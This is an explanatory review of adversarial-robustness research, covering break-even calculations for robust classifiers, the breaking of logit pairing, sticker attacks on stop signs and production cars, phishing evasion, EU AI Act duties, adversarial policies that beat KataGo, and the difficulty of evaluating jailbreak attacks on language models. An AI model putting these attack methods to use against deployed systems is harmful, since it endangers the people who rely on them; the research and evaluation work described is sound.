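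In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute, protects a model from realistic ones. For network traffic and malware, one of the unrealistic attacks was PGD, which does not enforce the rules that real inputs obey, such as that the total number of bytes in traffic must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. For text, the unrealistic attack inserted wrong characters and the realistic one substituted synonyms. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack.

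| Task | No defence | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting traffic from hijacked computers (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Detecting offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Classifying film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Detecting Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Protection gained from unrealistic examples extended to the realistic attack when both attacks moved inputs in similar directions. For traffic, the average cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.88, where 1 means the same direction, and both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the bytes sent from one network port. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and the realistic attack moved the files much further than the unrealistic one. Using four times as many unrealistic examples brought no further gain for malware.

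One weakness of the malware result is that the researchers computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network, because the detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees with no gradient to follow. Still, the detector reached 95.2% without any norm-bounded training, so designers who can generate realistic attacks may not need the norm ball.

The claim of necessity also fails if the ball is so large that it includes images of another class. To test this on MNIST, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* took 100 test digits and moved each towards a similar-looking digit of another class, within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. An attack counted as successful if roughly 70% or more of the human judges agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.3, the automated attack succeeded on 21% of the digits and the one with manual editing on 26%. At 0.4,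 the rates were 37% and 88%.

The researchers then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4 on the images. Its labels matched people's on 60% of the automated images and only 12% of the manual ones. Jacobsen (2019) likewise reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained for norm robustness were more vulnerable to such images than undefended classifiers. The problem affects fewer images at the smaller budgets used for colour photographs.

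It is easier to show that norm robustness is not sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues attacked Madry and colleagues' MNIST model, which nobody had broken under its own ℓ∞ threat model, by altering only the background around each digit. The digits stayed legible, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, which didn't use the model's weights, they drew a single line across each image at a random angle. This fooled the model within six tries for half of the digits.

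### When the protection is worth its cost

Goodfellow's dissent proposes choosing between two models by estimating the share of inputs that attackers will alter and picking the model that makes fewer mistakes overall. This avoids assuming either that no attacker will ever appear, which is too optimistic, or that every input comes from one, which is too pessimistic.

Call this share q. A model with clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R then has an overall accuracy of (1 − q)·C + q·R. The robust model loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs (the cost) and gains some on attacked inputs (the gain). It is the better choice when q·gain is greater than (1 − q)·cost, which means

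q > cost / (cost + gain)

RobustBench's standard CIFAR-10 network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack, while the leading robust network scores 93.68% and 73.71%. The robust network is 1.10 points less accurate on clean images and 73.71 points more accurate on attacked ones, so it gets more images right overall if attackers alter more than about 1.5% of them (1.10/74.81). Out of 10,000 images, it gets about 40 more right than the standard network if attackers alter 200, and about 35 fewer if they alter 100.

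The best standard model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, which widens the gap in clean accuracy to 5.82 points. If its accuracy under attack is also 0%, the threshold rises to about 7.3%.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight and assumes that attackers stay inside the norm ball. The table relaxes each assumption in turn. The last column shows the case where only one attack in ten stays inside the ball and both models fail against the rest.

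| Standard model | Basic threshold | If a mistake under attack is ten times as costly | If one attack in ten stays inside the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.78% clean accuracy | 1.5% | 0.15% | 13% |
| 99.5% clean accuracy | 7.3% | 0.8% | 44% |

The case for a robust model therefore depends more on what attackers do and how much harm they cause than on a few points of robust accuracy. Attackers target email filters every day but may never target an app that sorts holiday photographs. The share of altered inputs will probably also grow once attackers find that they work.

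A designer should also compare the robust model with protection outside the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command, which would expose hidden commands in a television advert. Apple's face unlock uses a depth map as well as a photograph, which makes some attacks harder. Measures like these may leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

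### How an overrated defence spoils the sum

The calculation is only as good as its figure for robust accuracy. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a defence for ImageNet that builds on adversarial training. For each training image x, they computed an attacked copy x̃ and compared the network's scores before softmax, known as logits. Training minimised

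J + λ · (average distance between f(x) and f(x̃))

Here J is the loss on clean and attacked images, f gives the logits, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The aim was for the network to give an image and its attacked copy nearly the same logits, as well as the same label.

They reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted white-box attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 0.7% for standard training and 3.9% for their version of adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell to 72%, which they considered acceptable. Their break-even plot showed that the defence was the better choice if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Gilmer and colleagues reprinted the plot in July 2018 as a good example of how to justify giving up some clean accuracy for robustness.

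The same month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that the defence's designers had released. The designers had tested it with at most ten attack steps. Engstrom and his co-authors ran targeted PGD for up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model give the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. Under untargeted attacks, accuracy was 0.1%. The defence had made the loss surface bumpier, which slowed the attack, but the model was about as fragile as an undefended one. With a gain of roughly zero, the break-even threshold rises from 7.1% to about 100%, so almost no amount of attacking would justify the loss of clean accuracy.

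The designers accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, therefore trained several versions themselves and tested another released model, for the smaller Tiny ImageNet dataset. Ten steps of PGD reduced that model's accuracy to 31.8%, and 400 steps from each of 100 random starting points reduced it to 3.6%.

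Logit pairing still helped slightly in some of Mosbach and colleagues' own versions. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, the best network with logit pairing kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best with adversarial training alone. On MNIST, adding logit pairing to adversarial training on a mix of clean and attacked images raised accuracy from 88.2% to 89.9%. The team could not tell whether these gains were real or came from a loss surface that was harder to search.

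Kannan and colleagues had warned that their defence was not yet enough to secure a real system and that someone might break it. A designer who relied on the 7.1% threshold would still have chosen the wrong model. Smaller errors in robust accuracy matter less. If the leading CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy were half the measured 73.71%, its threshold against RobustBench's standard network would rise from 1.5% to 2.9%.

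## Attacks on deployed systems and legal duties

Whether a robust model is worth its drawbacks depends on how, and how often, attackers alter a system's inputs, which no benchmark measures. Some evidence comes from tests on products that anyone can buy and from companies that face attackers every day.

### Patterned glasses and altered stop signs

The first attacks on deep networks changed the pixels of an image file. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues showed that a calculated pattern on a physical object could also fool a network. They printed patterns on paper, attached them to spectacle frames and photographed three wearers indoors. They knew the weights of the face recognition networks they attacked. Wearers trying only to avoid recognition succeeded in at least 80% of the pictures. Impersonating a particular person was harder, with success rates from about 16% to 100% depending on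 the wearer, the target and the network.

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to fool a small network that classifies cropped pictures of American road signs. They too knew its weights. The network labelled the stop sign as a speed limit sign in every still picture, taken from various distances and angles, and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

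These experiments showed that physical attacks are possible, but their conditions favoured the attacker. A production car has to find the sign in a street scene, its maker keeps the model secret, and its camera photographs the sign many times as the car approaches.

### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. Its altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving, and they were made without access to the system's model.

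Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such results hold more widely. They used four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They chose three published sticker attacks that make a sign undetectable, and generated each one using two publicly available detectors. They applied the attacks to a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognised both signs and the others only one, so there were 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in sunny weather.

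| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, according to its designers | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018), from the stop-sign research | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 |

The two successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, while the other 28 failed every time. FTE, which had the best published record and had previously fooled an unidentified commercial car, failed on all four.

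Poor copies of the attacks are an unlikely explanation. The code was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. In the original test conditions, their versions of RP2 and FTE worked almost as well as the originals, and their version of SIB worked better.

### Why laboratory success did not carry over

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its location, however long that takes. They parked each car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign.

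This memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and the stickers defeat the detector 90% of the time. The sign stays hidden all ten times in only about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). Memory makes it easier to get the car to see a sign that isn't there, because that attack has to work only once. If a fake sign fools the detector 10% of the time, a car with the same ten chances will register it at least once in about 65% of approaches.

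Published success rates are usually averages over video frames or distances, so they don't reflect this effect. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the rates for some published attacks with memory included, the rates fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the model.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it also resisted all six stop-sign attacks and the car that failed had it. Poor transfer of the attacks from public detectors to the cars' own models probably matters too.

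The study is also small. Three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 63%, so the result for any single combination is weak evidence. The 84 failed runs together, however, are strong evidence against a general attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure includes all sales of five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that one model represents its whole brand. They also measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, not whether it braked.

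*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports similar conclusions from a study of Microsoft systems with millions of users, in which the researchers had full access to the software. Physical adversarial objects worked in some video frames and failed in others, and a car that remembers earlier frames defeats this kind of attack. Even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded at the first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues therefore recommend cutting off users who submit several suspicious inputs, and treating unstable predictions across frames as a possible sign of attack.

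They also found weaknesses that a more robust classifier would not fix. Many came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, later models had to process data they were never designed to handle.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, for attackers who use the methods in research papers. They found no incident that they could trace to adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

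They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate the websites of known brands to steal passwords. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one commercial detector of this type works. Neural networks compare a page with the genuine pages of many brands. The system marks the page as phishing if it closely resembles one of them without being genuine, and lets it through if it resembles none. Analysts inspect the cases in between.

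In July 2022, the phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied gave uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers closely examined a sample of the rest and found simple tricks that scammers had used for decades, such as restyled company names and stretched logos, but no sign of gradient-based attacks.

This evidence cannot prove the claim in their paper's title. The 9,000 pages were the ones near the detector's decision boundary, but a well-optimised attack could make the detector confident that a page is harmless, so that the page never reaches the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues are more careful in their conference poster, where they concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

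Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They ran phishing detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Many of the evasive pages used simple changes, such as recolouring the logo or leaving it out. When the researchers altered logos themselves, both simple edits and calculated perturbations undermined the detectors that rely on logos. These detectors therefore have the weakness that laboratory attacks exploit, but scammers have easier ways to evade them.

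A phishing page has to fool its victim as well as the detector. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised the crude ones. A scammer can therefore change a page only as much as a distracted person will accept, but this allows much larger changes than a small norm ball does.

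### Costs and layers of defence

The effort an attack takes helps to explain the attackers' choices. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack in queries, but a scammer may care more about the hours of work.

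The researchers also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. Building such a tool has probably become easier since 2023, because AI agents can now do some of the programming.

Deployed systems also have protections outside the model. Facebook's spam detector had four layers. The upper layers blocked mass attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and deep learning was used mainly in the last layer, which few events reached. The system delayed its response, so spammers could not easily tell which of their actions had triggered it. Attackers who get no clear feedback can hardly use black-box attacks that query the target, but they can still try perturbations computed on a substitute model.

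*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some cases, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker would want.

In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intruders, repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. According to Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), ATLAS now also includes cases of malicious AI agents and of compromised servers that connect AI models to outside tools. Neither kind of case involves small changes to an image.

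### What practitioners fear

In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Data poisoning was the most common worry, and 25 of them lacked the tools to secure their models. Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Ares*, quote one response to the subject, "This looks futuristic", and add that practitioners are unwilling to give up accuracy for robustness. Eykholt, who led the stop-sign study, is a co-author.

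*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about how they use AI and compared the answers with six attacks that researchers often study. Each attack was possible against some of the systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is rarely available in practice.

These surveys measure concern and exposure better than they measure attacks, because a company without monitoring tools could be attacked without noticing. The answers are also at least three years old, and many companies have since started using AI in new ways.

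### The duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The European Commission's page on *Article 15* gives the full text.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's output can change unexpectedly for adversarial or natural reasons. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both cases, but Article 15 of the Act deals with them separately. Its paragraph on errors and faults suggests backup systems and fail-safe plans. The next paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples, which it defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This is the wide sense of the term, which includes stickers, stretched logos and unaltered inputs that an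 attacker picked because the model gets them wrong.

A system must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks, and the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. A maker could therefore argue that nobody has a reason to attack a particular system, or that human review deals with the problem better than adversarial training. The law requires protection of the whole system, and a robust model is only one way to provide it.

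### Which systems, and from when

The duty covers only high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's overview of the *AI Act* include remote face recognition, software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Ordinary spam filters, which attackers target every day, are not high-risk, so the duty does not cover them.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late.

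| Type of system | Example | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Remote face recognition, credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A | Medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section B | Cars, aircraft, machinery | Not directly |

The last row includes researchers' favourite example, a car that misreads a stop sign. The car falls under vehicle law, and Article 15 does not apply to it directly. The European Union intends to write corresponding requirements into the separate laws for these products. For machinery, which the 2026 amendments moved to Section B, those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

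A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A face recognition product launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 15.

### The missing standards

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a maker follows one, authorities assume that its system meets the matching requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the European Parliament's timeline of the *AI Act*, last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one on quality management in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

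Makers can also rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. The EU treats a system that meets the Act's main requirements as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers that part.

### NIST's taxonomy

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, in March 2025. The document is voluntary guidance. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage at which the attack occurs. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both the taxonomy and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

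NIST lists three defences against adversarial examples that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. It warns that they trade accuracy for robustness and require more computation, and it considers designing models that resist attack without losing accuracy an open problem. NIST therefore gives regulators no method that a law could simply prescribe.

### What a maker could show

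Neither Article 15 nor NIST's taxonomy sets a norm, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. Article 15 requires makers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it doesn't explicitly require them to include accuracy under attack. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, so such figures may come later.

Until then, makers have to make their own case. In its checklist for Article 15, the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS suggests records of accuracy, error rates and known limits, and reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The checklist has no legal force, but it shows the kind of paperwork an assessor might expect.

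The research suggests that a maker could also state who might attack the system and what they could change. If outsiders can upload image files, robust accuracy under an adaptive attack is relevant evidence, and a certificate could support it within its stated norm ball. If they can only stand in front of a camera, the maker would do better to test the finished product with physical objects, as Wang and colleagues did with cars. For example, a face recognition gate with high robust accuracy at 8/255 could still admit someone wearing patterned glasses.

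## Robustness as a test of human-like perception and of wider AI safety

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying robustness besides stopping attackers: to measure progress towards human-level abilities and to find out how a system behaves in the worst case. Both reasons hold even though real attacks are scarce.

The argument about human abilities starts from pictures like the altered panda, which look unchanged to people but lead the network to a different answer. On this view, the network must rely on something that people ignore, and robust accuracy measures how closely its perception resembles human perception.

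In the worst-case argument, the norm ball is a small version of the problem of making an AI system behave well on every input it could receive. If researchers cannot make a system reliable under slight changes to one picture, they can hardly expect to succeed with systems that accept any text.

### What robust networks share with people

Some evidence for the perception argument comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which can be displayed as a picture. The picture looks like noise for a standard network, but Tsipras and colleagues found that it follows edges and other features that people recognise when the network is adversarially trained. They also found that large perturbations computed on a robust network make an image resemble the wrong class. However, these are judgements by eye, and a gradient can look meaningful without matching how people recognise objects.

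Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a more direct test with 119 people. They computed perturbations for animal photographs on each of four ImageNet networks of the same design, one standard and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Participants saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of nine labels, such as dog, frog or crab.

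With perturbations of ℓ2 length 30 from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. Equally large perturbations from the standard network had little effect. When the perturbations targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, did not have this effect.

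The size of the change therefore cannot explain the result. The researchers used the robust network to find changes that affect people's perception, which suggests that the network shares some of people's sensitivities. The match was incomplete, because people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network did to be misled equally often.

A change of length 30 is ten times that network's training budget and equivalent to changing every value in the picture by about 20/255, which people can see. The experiment therefore also challenges the idea that people give the same answer throughout a ball of this size, as the human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images did for a smaller budget. A network that gave one answer across the whole ball would also differ from people.

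### Images on which robust networks disagree

If robustness made networks see as people do, highly robust networks should agree with one another wherever people agree. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images that people agree on but robust networks don't. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, with 42–62% accuracy under AutoAttack.

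For each image, they took two of the networks and assigned each a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched the output of an image generator for a picture that made each network confident in its assigned class. Earlier searches that altered pixels directly had often produced pictures that people could not recognise. The generator kept the pictures closer to photographs, although some still looked odd.

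For each of the six pairs of networks, the researchers kept three pictures for each of 56 combinations of classes, or 1,008 pictures in all. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, so ten people judged every picture. They chose between the two classes the networks had given and rated their confidence.

| Who predicts a participant's answer | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| One of the four networks, on images made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
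| One of the four networks, on images made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| One of 17 other robust networks, on all images | 60.7–73.2% |
| Another participant, on all images | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other nine participants, on images for each of the four networks | 85.0–86.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, where they scored between 45.3% and 54.5%. They also did no better when people said they were certain.

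The design of the study explains part of the first row. The two networks always disagree about a picture made for them, so each human answer matches exactly one of them. The average over the four networks must therefore be 50%, however closely they resemble people. Individual networks could still have scored well above or below that. If one had drawn the line between classes where people draw it, it could have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. The study found that none of the four stood out.

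The scores of the 17 other networks, which came from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, are easier to interpret because nobody made the pictures to mislead them. On average, these networks agreed with a given participant 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than another participant did.

### What the disagreement refutes

The study refutes the claim that a robust network must classify as people do. It also provides weaker evidence against using robust accuracy to measure human likeness. Among the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy under PGD and agreement with people. But 17 networks from the top of one leaderboard cover a narrow range of robustness, so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

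The study does not rule out a weaker version of the argument. It included no standard networks, so it cannot show that adversarial training leaves a network no closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by a group that included Tal Golan, a co-author of the new study. When a standard network and a robust one disagreed about a picture, people tended to agree with the robust one. Together with the results of Gaziv and colleagues, this suggests that making a standard network somewhat robust brings it closer to human perception, even if further gains in robustness do not.

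The pictures also lay outside the norm balls around real photographs. Adversarial training does not directly constrain how a network classifies pictures that far from its training images. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar mismatch in this region, where the images that even their most robust network assigned to a single class were far more varied than real photographs of that class.

Robustness to changes that people cannot see is necessary for seeing as people do, but it is not sufficient, because a network that passes this test may still differ from people on many other pictures. Human-like perception is primarily a scientific goal. It becomes a practical requirement only where people have to anticipate a system's mistakes, or where the right answer is whatever people would see.

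### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides a way to test the argument about worst cases without pixels or norms. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19 points. Each tries to control more of the board than the other, and captures the other's stones by surrounding them. The best programs have been far stronger than people for years.

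Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* why Go should be an easy setting in which to achieve robustness. The rules limit the attacker to legal moves, and nobody disputes who has won. The programs also learn by playing against an opponent, so their ordinary training resembles adversarial training. And Go has no fundamental trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, since a perfect player would beat both ordinary and unusual opponents.

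Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo uses a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves, and it searches ahead before choosing one. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo considers per move, and more visits make it stronger.

The researchers trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their program could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It learned only from its own moves, so its training did not push it to imitate KataGo's style. Its first version won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A simple rule prevented this, and the program then lost all 1,000 test games.

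When the attacker was trained again with the rule in place, it found a deeper weakness in KataGo that let it surround and capture a large group of stones arranged in a ring. KataGo is stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, but the attacker won 97.3% of games against it at that setting. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home computers, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

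The attacker lost to amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals, so the attacker's wins came from a specific flaw in KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to exploit the flaw by studying the attacker's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

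### Attempts to defend the programs

KataGo's developer responded with a form of adversarial training. From December 2022, a small share of the games KataGo played against itself began from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

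Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of adversarial training, which alternated between producing a new attacker and a new defender. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the way convolutional networks combine information from small regions of the board. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and two figures from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

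| Defended program | Attacker | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
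| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

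Win rates in different rows are hard to compare because the attackers received different amounts of training. Within each pair of rows, more search helps the defender, sometimes a great deal. After nine rounds of adversarial training, the defender lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had trained against. A newly trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computation, still beat it at 512 visits but almost never won at 4,096.

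Most of the successful attackers used some version of the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer points out that these include the new attacker in the nine-round experiment and the one that beat the transformer. People who learn to handle one ring have little trouble with the others, but the networks did not generalise like this. The transformer's failure shows that convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, since a program that mostly plays itself may rarely see positions it would never create.

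A later design looks more promising but has faced an easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attacker, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. The test used only those fixed games, and nobody trained a new attacker against the design. KataGo's May 2023 network also did very well against the original attacker.

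### What Go adds to the argument

The history of defences in Go closely resembles that of image defences. Training against a known attack works, but an attack designed for the defended system then succeeds. This supports the idea that norm balls are a model of something more general, because Go has none of the features peculiar to images, such as invisible changes by the attacker or ambiguous labels that could explain the losses. The Go systems' very high average skill also did not make them reliable in the worst case.

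The Go experiments also show that defences can partly succeed. The defences increased the computation needed for an attack, and Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training might make attacks on KataGo impractical. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so faster ways to find attacks could lead to better defences. The experiments used no KataGo network newer than May 2024, so they do not show how a current one would fare.

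But Go gives less support to the argument that work on images can guide solutions elsewhere. The researchers borrowed the general idea of adversarial training from that work, but they had no use for norm balls or certificates and had to redefine robustness. They defined a robust program as one that does not lose through blunders no human would make, and also as one that an attacker needs a lot of computation to beat.

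### The same formula for language models

A general formula makes it easier to see what changes when the system is a large language model (LLM), which produces text. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) give one in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. For a model f and an input x, the worst change is

max over x′ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x′))

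Here C(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker may use instead of x, and d measures how different the two outputs are. For an image classifier, C(x) is the norm ball, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise.

For a language model, f(x) is a probability distribution over every possible reply. Two replies can use different words and mean the same thing, or differ by one word and mean the opposite, so no simple distance can serve as d. Researchers also rarely limit C(x), which usually contains every text someone could type.

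In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate as a result. The co-authors include Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, whose attacks broke many of the image defences.

Success is harder to judge for attacks on language models than for attacks on classifiers, whose answers either match the label or do not. A developer who wants a language model never to give harmful answers needs a definition of harm, and people disagree about it. Even when they agree on the aim, someone without expertise may not be able to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Researchers therefore often use a second language model to judge the replies. Some judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even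 if the reply is useless. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get an almost perfect score and still miss every harmful reply that the judge misses.

**Limits on the attacker.** For images, the norm ball is meant to keep the original label correct. A harmful reply from a language model is harmful whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Without a shared limit, two teams can test the same defence against attackers of very different strength. Some studies let the attacker alter the model's weights, which would make attacking a classifier trivial.

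Attacks on language models are harder to search for than attacks on image classifiers, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount and follow the gradient, but can only change text one word or word fragment at a time. Rando and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues both report that people find failures that automated attacks miss, so a low success rate for an automated attack is poor evidence that a model is robust. One of the standard checks for gradient masking also stops working. An attack that can change an image without limit should always defeat the classifier, so if it fails, the attack is faulty. Automated attacks on language models fail even without limits. Both studies date from 2024, and AI agents have since become much better at such searches, so people may no longer be better than automated attacks at finding failures.

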